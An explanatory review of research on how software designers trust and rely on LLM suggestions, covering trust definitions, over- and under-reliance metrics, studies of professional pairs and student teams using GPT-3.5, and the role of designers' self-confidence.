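# How people calibrate trust in LLM suggestions during collaborative software design

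## Software design, trust and reliance

Software design means deciding what parts a system has, how they interact and why, before or alongside writing the code. People often do it together, and since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many of them have also had access to a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a program trained on vast amounts of text that answers typed requests through a chat window or, as an agent, carries out whole tasks. It can produce a database layout or a comparison of two architectures in seconds. Some of its output is very good, but some is wrong in ways that take a long time to notice. Designers therefore have to keep deciding whether to ask the LLM, believe its answer and use it.

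Researchers describe these decisions in terms of trust and reliance, and they use both words more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. An example design makes the narrower meanings easier to follow.

### What designers produce

In *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design*, Jackson, Cha and colleagues (2026) asked 18 pairs of software professionals to design a phone app that helps university students find somewhere to park a bicycle. They chose this task partly because it needs no special knowledge. The pairs started from a requirements document with the app's goal, six key features and mock-ups of the screens. Such a document leaves most of the design open. For instance, a requirement that students can see which racks have space doesn't specify where the number of free spaces comes from.

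Designers turn the requirements into design artifacts, the concrete products of design work. One possible set, invented for illustration, includes a data model, a class diagram and an architecture choice. The data model lists what the system must store and how the items connect: racks, each with a location and capacity; students; and parking sessions, each of which links one student to one rack with a start and end time. The class diagram similarly describes the program's structure. Programmers usually draw it in UML (the Unified Modeling Language, a standard set of diagram types), with a box for each kind of object and lines for the relationships between them. The architecture choice determines the system's largest pieces, such as whether one server program with one database handles everything or maps, accounts and rack counts each get a separate service.

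Most of these choices are trade-offs. For example, a sensible team could choose either of two data models for counting free spaces. One stores a single number for each rack, and the app subtracts one when a student parks and adds one when the student leaves. The other stores every parking session and calculates the number on demand. The single number is simple and quick to read. Stored sessions preserve a history, but they require keeping more data, including a record of where named students were and when.

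### Why a design suggestion is hard to check

Now suppose the LLM proposes the single number. Is that a good suggestion?

If the LLM had written a function, the designers could run it on some inputs and check the results. Tests miss many faults, but a failing test at least shows that something is wrong. Designers can't run a data model this way. Software can check that a UML diagram follows the rules of the notation, but checking its meaning is harder. Jackson and colleagues cite earlier work in which ChatGPT's class diagrams had correct syntax but the wrong meaning, and designers needed substantial effort to repair them. They also cite a more favorable result, in which LLMs helped experts reach an acceptable model faster than they could by hand. Current LLMs are far stronger than the ones in those studies, but designers still can't test a data model by running it.

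Designers also have no correct answer to check an LLM's suggestions against. When several designs are acceptable, a difference between the LLM's data model and the designer's own is little evidence that either is wrong.

The effects of a design choice can also take months to appear. Suppose the app launches in September with the single number. Some students forget to tell the app when they ride away, so the count becomes less and less accurate, and nobody can correct it because the app has no record of who parked where. In February the facilities office asks which racks fill up on Monday mornings, so that it can build more in the right places, but the app never stored that history. The automated tests passed the whole time because the programmers wrote them to match the data model, and the code followed that model.

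Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that, in software work generally, bugs and security holes introduced through an AI assistant's output tend to surface late and often affect someone else, such as a reviewer, a security team or the users. The developer responsible may have left the company by then. An individual can therefore rationally feel little risk while the risk to the system stays the same or grows. The argument is based on how companies organise software work rather than on measurements, but it fits the bicycle app well.

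They also describe "trust laundering", in which developers who have little trust in the AI's output instead trust the tests and reviews that are supposed to catch its errors. This is riskier in design than in coding, because tests that programmers derive from a flawed data model will not expose the flaw.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

Research on trust in machines is much older than LLMs, and its early cases come from transport and industry. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, includes the case of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automatic navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

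Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention may or may not lead to an action, which is reliance. Other factors can affect this process, such as workload, the person's confidence in their own skill, or the effort of switching the machine on.

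For a designer with an LLM, then, trust is a willingness to depend on the LLM under uncertainty, and reliance is the observable act of using its output. (Strictly, Lee and See would class willingness as an intention, one step further along the chain. An influential 1995 definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman makes it the core of trust. On either account trust is a state of mind, while reliance shows up in the design document.)

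*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), a study of trivia teams, distinguishes reliance by delegation, where people let the AI act without seeing its answer, from reliance by adoption, where they look at the answer and then decide whether to use it. In software design, people delegate when they tell an agent to build the data model and carry on, and adopt when they read a proposed data model and copy it into the design.

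People may rely on advice from a source they don't trust, or reject advice from one they do. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who doesn't trust a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available. A client may also trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular recommendation. In software design, someone with ten minutes left might paste in an LLM's class diagram that they would never defend. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people accept AI advice despite reservations about the system. That paper concerns personal and moral advice, where, as in software design, there may be no single correct answer.

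Outside design, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Self-reported reliance is therefore informative, but it explains only about 18% of the variation in behaviour (0.425 squared).

### Trustworthiness, calibration and distrust

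Trustworthiness is a property of the thing trusted. For an LLM, it mostly means how dependable the output is, whatever people believe about it. Mayer et al. divided perceived trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability applies to an LLM fairly easily. Benevolence and integrity fit less easily, and Baltes et al. tie them largely to the companies behind the tools, through how those companies design the interaction, select training data and build in safeguards.

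Some philosophers go further and deny that anyone can trust an AI, because it has no values and cannot betray anyone. Niemann and Schmid (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Coding*, take the objection seriously but answer that users perceive chatbots as human-like and trustworthy regardless, and that the relevant intentions may be those of the developers. This dispute matters little for software design, because whether or not "trust" is the right word, the designer has some expectation about the output and either acts on it or doesn't.

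Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how dependable the LLM is on the task at hand. An LLM might be right in nine out of ten answers about database products but only five out of ten about how the classes in an unusual system should relate. A designer who expects seven out of ten on both is right on average but trusts the LLM too little on databases and too much on classes. This designer's trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity. They add that trust also needs resolution, meaning that a large difference in capability should produce a large difference in trust. Niemann and Schmid favour a more practical description for LLMs, in which a person with calibrated trust has a mental picture of where a particular model starts to make errors.

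Trust can also be well calibrated by luck. A designer who has never checked an LLM's data models might still trust them to the right degree. Baltes and colleagues explain that philosophers would call this trust well-grounded but not justified, because the designer has no evidence for it. The trust will probably become miscalibrated if the LLM or the task changes.

Lee and See use "distrust" for any trust that falls short of what the machine can do, and Niemann and Schmid follow them. This definition covers both someone who has never tried an LLM on an architecture question and merely lacks trust, and someone who expects the LLM to fail or mislead them. Both may turn down the same good suggestion, but only the second has an active attitude, and it is clearer to reserve the word "distrust" for that.

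### The trouble with acceptance rates

Tools that suggest code can log which suggestions a developer accepts. Some software research, including work with co-authors from companies that have a commercial interest in adoption, has treated the acceptance rate as a measure of trust. Baltes and colleagues wrote their review largely to protest this practice.

They searched 2,670 papers published between 2022 and 2024 in five leading software engineering conferences and journals, and found 58 that mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three of the 58 defined trust, and only one used an established model of it. In a separate sample from information systems research, 20 of 24 papers built on an existing model. The contrast with human-computer interaction, the other field they compared, is weaker than their summary suggests, since 11 of the 24 human-computer interaction papers did not explicitly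 refer to an existing model either.

They object that acceptance depends on factors other than trust, such as time pressure, the kind of task and the consequences of a mistake. Many developers, they point out, distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but adopt them anyway. They also argue that even if acceptance measured trust perfectly, it would not show whether the trust was deserved. A tool maker who raises the acceptance rate may only have persuaded people to take more bad suggestions.

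They still see some uses for acceptance data. It may serve as a rough proxy when researchers compare two ways of presenting the same suggestions, and developers' own acceptance histories can help them judge what the tool can do.

Other ways of measuring trust also have problems. Baltes and colleagues concede that a questionnaire cannot capture a moment when someone actually made themselves vulnerable. The most detailed questionnaire Niemann and Schmid found was written for automated driving, and many of its 19 items are vague. They also considered the trust game, a standard experiment in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player chooses how much to return. When they tried the game with ChatGPT, the model always returned exactly half, which they attributed to descriptions of the game in its training data.

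### Two ways to be wrong

What an acceptance rate leaves out is whether the accepted suggestions were any good. Call a suggestion sound if it would serve the requirements, and flawed if it would not. Overreliance is the use of an output that is wrong or unsuitable. Under-reliance is the rejection of an output that would have helped, or the failure to seek it in the first place. For suggestions that a designer has actually seen, each has a simple rate:

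overreliance rate = flawed suggestions accepted ÷ all flawed suggestions

under-reliance rate = sound suggestions rejected ÷ all sound suggestions

In a hypothetical case, two designers receive the same 20 suggestions for the bicycle app, 15 sound and 5 flawed. Designer A accepts only the 15 sound ones. Designer B accepts 10 of the sound ones and all 5 flawed ones.

| | Designer A | Designer B |
|---|---|---|
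| Sound suggestions accepted | 15 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Acceptance rate | 75% | 75% |
| Overreliance rate | 0% | 100% |
| Under-reliance rate | 0% | 33% |

Suppose designers A and B each accept 15 of the same 20 LLM suggestions, 15 of which are sound. A accepts all the sound ones, which is the best possible selection. B makes the worst possible selection, accepting all five flawed suggestions and only ten sound ones. Their acceptance rates are identical, but B made the right call on only 10 of the 20 suggestions and would have got 15 right by accepting everything without reading it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use a similar example to argue that researchers should distinguish the amount of reliance from its quality. If seven of ten recommendations are correct and a person follows seven of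 the ten, the share of correct final decisions can be anywhere between 40% and 100%.

Both rates are necessary because a designer who rejects every suggestion never over-relies, and one who accepts every suggestion never under-relies. Avoiding both errors is usually called appropriate reliance, which means agreeing with the AI when it is correct and disagreeing when it is not. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as one common definition but notes that the literature has not defined the term well.

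These rates are hard to apply to software design. Somebody has to judge which suggestions are sound, and competent judges may disagree. If a designer already has an equally good data model, rejecting the LLM's version counts as under-reliance even though the design is no worse. The rates also leave out cases where a designer never asks for help, because there is no suggestion to reject. They give a misnamed field the same weight as an architecture that fails once the system is in use. And designers often take half a suggestion and change the rest, which is neither acceptance nor rejection.

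Looking only at results avoids some of these problems. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that don't measure the two rates and instead test whether the person and the AI together do better than the person alone. In software design, this would mean grading whole designs, which would show whether the LLM helped but not which suggestions the designers misjudged.

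### The stricter measure

The two rates can also count coincidental agreement as acceptance. Suppose Designer C ignores the LLM and always keeps their own idea, but is good enough that their ideas match all 15 sound suggestions and differ from all 5 flawed ones. C scores 0% on both rates, the same as A, without having relied on the LLM.

Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by recording the person's answer both before and after they see the AI's advice. They exclude cases where the first answer already agreed with the AI because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes, nobody can infer reliance from them. They calculate two rates from the remaining cases. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their first answer when it was right and the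 AI was wrong. These rates describe C much more fairly. C scores five out of five on self-reliance and gets no score for AI reliance, because C was never wrong where the LLM was right.

The field has not settled on either approach. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten used the simpler view, ten used the stricter one and two used a third. The reviewers' own formulas for over- and under-reliance divide by the number of cases with initial disagreement, not by all flawed or all sound suggestions, so percentages from different studies may not be comparable even when they have the same name. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers. Most work of this kind concerns tasks with a fixed right answer, and the reviewers warn that generative AI may need different measures.

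The stricter measure was built for right-or-wrong answers, so it can't account for cases where a designer and an LLM disagree but are both right. It also changes the activity under study by requiring people to answer independently first. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions involve no independent first answer, and that people who have given one may cling to it. Most pairs of designers, for example, would not finish their own data model before consulting the LLM.

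## How pairs and student teams used an LLM to design software

Most of the direct evidence on how people trust LLMs while designing software together comes from two studies that share two authors. One gave pairs of professionals a design task, and the other followed student teams through a course. A third study combines design conversations that developers posted on GitHub with a survey of practitioners. It is larger and includes more kinds of design work, but mostly covers individuals using ChatGPT.

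### Eighteen professional pairs

The 36 people who designed the bicycle parking app all lived in the United States. Jackson and colleagues recruited them through personal contacts and LinkedIn, didn't pay them, and asked each volunteer to bring a partner. Participants averaged 11 years of professional experience, though some had one year and others more than 20. Twenty-five worked in technical roles such as engineer or architect, and the rest included product managers and user-experience designers. Most had already used an LLM at work, but only three had used one to design software.

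The sessions ran from September 2023 to February 2024 over Zoom, and all but one pair worked from separate places. Each pair had up to 90 minutes and took 82 on average. The researchers supplied a chat tool that sent prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, and logged every exchange. Participants could use it as much or as little as they liked, alongside any other tools.

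*Exploring Creativity in Human-Human-LLM Collaborative Software Design* (Jackson, Prikladnicki and colleagues, 2026) is a companion paper on the same sessions. According to it, the researchers told participants that the design would be judged on completeness, which may have nudged them towards the LLM because it produces a lot of material quickly.

Pairs are practical to study because people who design together explain themselves aloud. Two researchers watched every recording together. For each use of the LLM, they noted why the pair asked, how the pair worded the prompt, what the partners said about the answer and what they did next. The researchers compared these notes with the chat logs, the finished designs and exit interviews, which averaged 26 minutes. But they interviewed the partners together, so anyone who disagreed with their partner about the LLM had to say so in front of them.

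### Four roles for the LLM

Every pair began by reading the requirements, talking them over and dividing the job into artifacts, such as an architecture and a data model, without asking the LLM how to divide it. After that their approaches differed, and Jackson and colleagues sorted the pairs by the role each gave the LLM.

Two pairs gave the LLM no role in their design work. Pair 3 only checked that it worked. Pair 11 searched Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and used the LLM twice, once to compare its answer with what they had found and once to thank it. The two pairs' reasons included the effort of explaining the problem, confidence in their own ability, and distrust.

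Five pairs used the LLM as an information source. They asked short questions, usually without describing the app, and wrote the whole design themselves. Pair 5 sent four prompts, three of them about Google Maps. Pair 17 sent 14, on topics including how to store access keys safely in a phone app.

Eight pairs used the LLM as a generator, meaning it produced at least one artifact that went into the design document, usually after the pair had changed it. Pair 1 asked for a data model early on, edited it, and then asked for a matching set of APIs (the operations the phone app can call on the server).

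The last three pairs had the LLM produce the whole design. They wrote nothing outside the chat and steered the LLM with a long series of prompts and corrections. Pair 7 got as far as a detailed class diagram, while pairs 9 and 14 stopped at the main components and how they interact.

These roles describe how pairs relied on the LLM, not how much they believed its output. A producer pair used the LLM to write the entire document but might have believed very little of it until the third correction.

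Design experience did not appear to affect the role pairs gave the LLM, but a sample this small could miss a fairly large effect. In only four pairs were both members novices, with less than three years of experience. One of these pairs gave the LLM no role, one used it for information and two used it as a generator. Experience with LLMs seems a more promising explanation, because each of the three producer pairs had at least one member who had used LLMs extensively, though three pairs are too few to be sure.

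The label on any single pair also deserves some caution. Jackson and colleagues list pair 10 as an information-source pair but later say that one of its members used the LLM as a producer. The companion paper again groups pair 10 with the information seekers.

### Six kinds of help

The researchers also counted the kinds of help the pairs asked for. A pair could ask for several kinds, and the list includes only those that at least three pairs wanted.

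| Kind of help | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Create an artifact | Draft a data model | 12 |
| Seek information | Explain the Google Maps API | 10 |
| General design help | Give advice on UML | 7 |
| Explore the problem | Estimate how many people will use the app | 5 |
| Explore solutions | Describe what the server side could look like | 5 |
| Make a decision | Choose a framework for building the app | 3 |

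(The count of 12 is slightly puzzling. The researchers link requests for artifacts to the generator and producer roles, which add up to only 11 pairs.)

Pairs came closest to delegating when they asked the LLM to make a decision. Pair 14 asked it to choose a widely supported framework that was easy to learn. It recommended React Native, a toolkit for building phone apps, and they adopted it. Pair 6 asked which server architecture to use and got a list of trade-offs with no recommendation, so they had to choose themselves. How much a pair could delegate therefore depended partly on whether the model recommended an option, and newer models may behave differently.

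### Thirty-six student teams

*Using Generative AI in Software Design Education* (Jackson, Liu and van der Hoek, 2025) describes a ten-week undergraduate course in autumn 2023, with 179 students in 36 teams. Most were in their third or fourth year. They had passed three programming courses, but many had never designed software.

The course had three design projects, each worth a fifth of the grade. The instructors discouraged students from using ChatGPT in the first one so that they could learn some design before relying on an LLM. By the second project, the students had studied 11 practices of expert designers, such as generating alternatives and focusing on the essence of a problem. They had also watched a demonstration of three ways to draft a class diagram with ChatGPT: pasting in the whole problem, starting with a small piece of it, or starting from its overall goal.

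The second project was a traffic simulator to teach civil engineering students about signal timing. Each team had to deliver a list of stakeholders (the people with an interest in the system), a class diagram, and pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) for moving the simulation forward by one step. Teams also had to hold at least ten conversations with ChatGPT, each for a different purpose, with at least two members writing the prompts and reviewing the answers together. One team paid for GPT-4 Turbo, and the others used GPT-3.5 Turbo.

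The student teams produced 360 conversations with ChatGPT, and 30 teams also handed in written reflections. The students asked for many of the same things as the professionals, including ideas, first drafts and facts, such as how the sensors at traffic lights work. Most teams wanted help with the class diagram and the pseudocode, and fewer wanted help with the stakeholders. Some also asked ChatGPT to check their work. One team listed its 12 classes and asked what was missing, and ChatGPT suggested nine more. In their reflections, teams overwhelmingly called ChatGPT's designs a helpful starting point, but said that people had to correct them and lead the process.

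Those reflections are limited evidence of how teams used ChatGPT. Students wrote them as coursework for teachers who had just taught them to review and revise its output, so a team that had pasted in a diagram without reading it had good reason not to say so. Each team also wrote as a group, which hides any disagreement among its members.

The conversation logs are firmer evidence, but they leave out what team members said to each other or edited in another tool. The course required ten conversations, so the number of conversations is not evidence of how much students trusted the LLM. This quota may also partly explain why only about 30% of the conversations contained four or more prompts. Jackson and colleagues suggest that other teachers ask for fewer and longer conversations.

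### When ChatGPT became optional

After the simulator, teams had a week to adapt their design to changed requirements, and this time ChatGPT was optional. Only 15 of the 36 teams submitted conversation logs. ChatGPT was also optional in the third project, an augmented-reality app with an environmental theme, and 14 teams submitted logs.

Jackson and colleagues were puzzled by the apparent drop in ChatGPT use and weren't sure that use had fallen at all. They had asked teams to submit logs if they used ChatGPT, but no longer gave marks for doing so, so some teams may have used it without submitting logs. The researchers also wondered whether the third project suited ChatGPT less well, but thought this unlikely because some teams did use it there. We therefore can't conclude from the data that most teams tried ChatGPT, found it wanting and gave it up.

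Another possibility is that teams valued ChatGPT mainly for getting started, and when the requirements changed they already had a design to work from. This could explain the first drop, but not the third project, where everyone started from nothing again and the number of logs stayed about the same.

The researchers recommend providing a chat tool that records conversations automatically and awarding some marks for explaining why a team did or didn't use it. The professional pairs had such a tool, and 16 of the 18 chose to use it for their design. But researchers had just given them a user guide to it and were recording the session, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often designers use an LLM when nobody is watching.

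### Design conversations on GitHub

Developers sometimes paste links to their ChatGPT conversations into code or bug discussions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs in Software Design*, collected 3,217 conversations that developers had shared on GitHub between May 2023 and January 2025. They judged 291 of these to be about design and found 376 separate design tasks in them.

The largest group, with 73 tasks, concerned interfaces, such as what a phone app can request from its server. Another 62 tasks concerned design patterns, which are standard, named solutions to common programming problems. Architecture accounted for 52 and data models for 43. When developers opened a task, they most often wanted knowledge (32%) or code that met some design constraint (30%). They asked ChatGPT to recommend a design in 24% of tasks and to check one in 14%.

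The median task took five rounds of prompt and answer. Architecture tasks had a median of 11, and developers never finished one in a single round. Design pattern tasks had a median of two, and almost half took only one. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because patterns are well documented, whereas a good architecture depends on the details of the project. They also warn that the number of rounds doesn't measure difficulty or success. A long exchange could result from careful questioning or from repeated failures to get a usable answer.

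In June 2025 the same researchers emailed 1,130 people and received 65 valid survey responses (5.8%). Participants described benefits and limitations in their own words, and the researchers grouped the answers.

The most common benefit, mentioned by 25 people, was that LLMs were better than search engines for finding design information. Another 22 said that LLMs caught flaws in a design early. Nine mentioned help with choosing technologies, and seven said that LLMs helped a team agree on what its terms meant. The remaining benefits were having less routine work to do, getting to know an existing project faster, and getting new ideas.

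The most common complaint, from 32 people, was that the answers were too long. Code that wouldn't run came next, with 28. Eleven people had trouble uploading their project's files, and eight said that answers depended too heavily on the context they supplied. Others complained about invented content or the difficulty of getting their requirements across. Long answers are more work to judge because a designer has to read them first.

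All eight complaints about context came from people with more than five years of experience. Experienced designers may work on systems with more context to convey, or they may notice more readily when it is missing. The numbers are too small to tell.

Some of the survey's rules for valid responses matter for the study of trust. The researchers excluded anyone who said they never used LLMs for design questions, so the survey contains no outright refusers like pair 11. They also rejected responses as inconsistent if the same point appeared as both a benefit and a drawback, but a sensible designer could hold that view. An LLM's knowledge of many technologies might be useful in one situation and cause needless complications in another. The GitHub conversations have a similar gap, because developers chose which ones to publish and probably kept failed or embarrassing ones private.

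### What nobody graded

These three studies report a lot about how people used suggestions and what they thought of them. None of the studies scored the suggestions for correctness, so they can't show whether anyone's trust was calibrated.

Pair 15 asked the LLM for non-functional requirements, which specify qualities such as speed and security, and kept three of the ten it suggested. If all ten would have improved the app, the pair wrongly rejected seven, an under-reliance rate of 70%. If only those three would have improved it, the pair chose perfectly. Their selectiveness looks like good judgement, but the recording doesn't show which case is true.

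The companion paper comes closest to assessing the designs. Jackson and colleagues searched them for creative elements, which had to be new, surprising and valuable compared with the requirements document. They found 29, in 13 of the 18 designs. Fifteen came from the designers, nine directly from the LLM and five from a mixture of the two. Five of the 16 pairs who used the LLM had no creative elements, while both pairs who didn't use it had some.

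A design element can be creative without being sound. Pair 8 asked the LLM for a data model of a parking lot and got one that included the number of available spots, which they added to their design. The researchers counted this as a creative element, and it does seem useful, but the creativity coding did not cover whether the number would stay accurate in use.

The stakes were also low. Nobody was going to build the professionals' app, and the students risked a grade but would never have to maintain a traffic simulator. People might check the LLM's suggestions much more carefully when they have to work with a design for years, or less carefully when they have a deadline approaching and other work to do.

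Experts could still grade some of the LLM's suggestions, because Wang and colleagues have published their conversations. But the experts would often lack the details of the project, which matter most for questions about architecture.

### Since GPT-3.5

The pair study came out in July 2026, more than two years after its last session. Jackson and colleagues say it should be repeated with a newer LLM, but they don't expect radically different results. They think that designers like to stay in control and that a better model is unlikely to change habits such as sharing one chat or staying close to the first solution they see.

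They may well be right about sharing a chat. The four roles seem more likely to change, because they depend on what the LLM can do. Pair 18, for example, repeatedly prompted the LLM for an architecture diagram in a valid format before giving up. With a model that got the format right the first time, the pair might have let it produce much more of the design.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study repeating either the pair study or the course with a newer model. The study most similar to the course is *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026), which examined 43 students at the University of Victoria in autumn 2025. The students spent a semester designing and building a web application in teams of four or five, and their teachers encouraged them to use AI. Researchers from outside the course ran focus groups with eight of the 16 teams.

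Some students described letting the AI's judgment replace their own, first on architecture and then on code, until they were stuck with a system they had made but couldn't understand. Others kept relying on their own judgment or returned to it. The 2023 reflections contain little as bleak as the first group's accounts. Stronger tools may partly explain the difference, but the students described here also had to build what they designed, often with unfamiliar technology and under deadlines they found hard to meet.

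The way researchers ask questions may also affect what they find. Cassee and colleagues report that their multiple-choice survey questions missed the problem, which emerged only when students described their experience in their own words. Students may also admit things to an outsider that they would leave out of graded coursework.

In *A-SAW*, Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026) studied a large company where an AI agent drafts architecture documents from project files and a person must approve each draft. They compared 13 of the agent's documents with the human-written versions it had started from, and the agent's scored higher by a median of 19 percentage points. The agent also had better templates and more background material, so the improvement isn't due to the agent alone. Thirteen practitioners then tried the system for half an hour each. None expressed unconditional confidence in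 the diagrams it generated, and 11 rejected using its output without human review.

This study can't show whether the practitioners' guarded trust was under-reliance, even though the documents scored highly. The scores measured whether a document was complete, consistent, traceable to its requirements and readable by software. As Klatt and colleagues point out, the scores didn't measure whether the design was good, which was one of the things the practitioners wanted to know before trusting it.

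Newer tools may also have changed which tasks people trust an LLM with. After using GPT-3.5, a member of pair 2 thought that LLMs suited "greenfield design", meaning a new system with no existing code. Participants in a focus group described in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) found that AI agents struggle when they start from an empty repository, and used agents more readily to document decisions about existing systems. The bicycle app and the traffic simulator were both designed from scratch, so neither study shows how people judge suggestions for a system that is already running.

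## Confidence in one's own skill

Whether an LLM is worth asking depends partly on how well the designer could do the task without it. Someone who has designed ten booking systems may see little to gain from a generated data model for the eleventh, while someone who has never drawn a data model may gladly accept the same suggestion. The two might trust the LLM equally but differ in self-confidence, the belief that they can do the task themselves.

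Self-confidence can either reduce or increase reliance on an LLM. It can keep people from asking for suggestions at all, or make them willing to hand over a whole design because they expect to notice if the result is bad. People with little confidence may accept a suggestion because they have no alternative.

### Comparing the tool with oneself

Research comparing people's trust in a system with their confidence in their own skill began with industrial automation. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurization plant with three controllers, which they could leave on automatic or operate by hand. The operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A statistical model that combined these ratings with each operator's general leaning for or against automation explained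 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in their use of automatic control. These figures are high partly because the model includes those leanings, so they don't show how much the ratings explain by themselves.

Lee and Moray (1994) published the result in a journal under the same title. As Lee and See summarise it, operators with high self-confidence and low trust preferred manual control, while those with low self-confidence leaned towards the automatic controller. Trust in a controller was also independent of self-confidence, so researchers can't infer one from the other. What matters for reliance is the gap between them:

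confidence gap = confidence in the tool − confidence in oneself

The larger the gap, the more likely people are to use the tool.

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts from researchers who write code, most of them at American universities. Each person described a task they had used an AI tool for and rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in doing it alone and in the tool's ability to do it. Confidence in working alone rose with programming experience (a correlation of 0.28), but confidence in the tool did not (−0.01). On average, people with less than about four years' experience rated the tool above themselves, while those with more did the reverse. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the lack of a trend in confidence in the tool may be misleading, because people probably didn't use the tool for tasks they expected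 it to fail at, and so couldn't describe such cases.

Comparing confidence in the LLM with confidence in oneself leads to a good decision only if the designer ranks the two correctly. Suppose that, for a certain kind of data model, the LLM's draft would be sound 80% of the time and the designer's own draft 60% of the time. A designer who judges the LLM correctly but puts their own rate at 90% will work alone and get a worse result on average, because their trust in the LLM is calibrated but their self-confidence is not. Another designer with the same actual rates who underestimates both by 30 points will rightly use the LLM.

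Lee and See collected evidence that people's confidence in their own skill often doesn't match their actual skill. In one experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. In another, students were more self-confident than pilots and less willing to hand tasks to automation. The researchers attributed this to the pilots' greater familiarity with automation. Software designers may find it especially hard to correct their judgement of the LLM or of themselves, because they get little timely feedback when a bad data model causes trouble only months later.

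### Confidence as a reason not to ask

Pair 11 hardly used the LLM while designing the bicycle app. One member told Jackson and colleagues that the task held nothing the partners "couldn't figure out" together. That member also distrusted the LLM's answers and wanted to find other search results. High self-confidence and low trust could both explain why the pair made so little use of the LLM, so we can't tell which mattered more. Despite their confidence, the pair sought outside help on Stack Overflow.

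Nobody graded pair 11's design, so we don't know whether their confidence made it worse. An experiment on tutoring gives some idea of the harm such confidence can do, because each question had an agreed answer. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. They counted praise as effective if the tutor recognised a specific effort instead of just saying "good job". Each participant judged 20 responses without AI and 80 with advice from GPT-4, which was presented differently in each of four rounds. The researchers selected cases so that the advice was right 80% of the time.

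| Share of judgements that were wrong | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the AI got wrong, no advice shown | 52% | 54% |
| Cases the AI got wrong, advice shown | 70% | 80% |
| Cases the AI got right, no advice shown | 25% | 22% |
| Cases the AI got right, advice shown | 18% | 11% |

(The rows with advice average the four rounds that included it. The overall figures that Chen and colleagues give also count the round without advice. These are 66.0% for tutors and 74.4% for lay people when the AI was wrong, and 19.5% and 13.1% when it was right.)

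Bad advice misled the tutors less than it misled the lay people, but good advice also helped the tutors less. Because most of the advice was good, the lay people did better overall in the rounds with AI, getting about 75.5% of their judgements right compared with 71.6% for the tutors. Someone who followed the AI every time would have been right 80% of the time. If the error rates in the table stayed the same, the tutors would beat the lay people only when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

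Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors were sceptical or felt confident in their own expertise, but didn't measure confidence. The tutors were also no better at the task without AI. They judged 69.6% of cases correctly and the lay people 71.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone had just completed a short training module on effective praise, which may have erased the tutors' advantage. The tutors were also much younger, averaging 22 years old against 39. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that real expertise leads to under-reliance. It may instead show what happens when training gives people a reason to trust their own judgment without making them more accurate. A senior designer who is better than the LLM at architecture should override it often.

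### Confidence as a licence to delegate

The pairs who relied on the LLM most may have been as confident as pair 11. Pairs 7, 9 and 14 each included an experienced LLM user and discussed early on how best to use the LLM. Good initial results seem to have encouraged them to have it produce the whole design. Jackson and colleagues suggest that these pairs were confident in their ability to use an LLM and in their design skills, which would let them evaluate its output. A member of pair 7 said that "you have to check, you cannot just trust what it generates".

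The researchers inferred this confidence from behaviour rather than measuring it. The early success might also have raised the pairs' trust even if they weren't unusually sure of themselves. But if Jackson and colleagues are right, the gap between trust and self-confidence can't fully predict reliance. A designer might think their own class diagram would be better than the LLM's and still ask the LLM for one, because drawing it takes time and they expect to spot any mistakes. That decision depends on how confident they are that they can evaluate the output.

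Hao-Ping Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of tasks. For each task, participants separately rated their confidence in doing it without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the AI's output. They also said whether they had thought critically while doing the task, and answered yes for 59% of the examples.

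People were less likely to report critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more likely to report it when they were more confident in themselves or in their ability to evaluate the output. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, add that general trust in generative AI was not a significant predictor in the survey. People's beliefs about the particular task seem to predict critical thinking better than their attitude to AI as a whole.

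These results fit the idea that confident people can delegate and still pay attention. But they are correlations between self-reports, so they don't show whether people check an AI's work because they doubt it or doubt it because they checked and found mistakes. The survey also didn't measure whether people caught errors, which is different from thinking critically. Fewer than a fifth of the participants worked in computing or mathematics, and the survey excluded people who avoid AI, as pair 11 did during their session.

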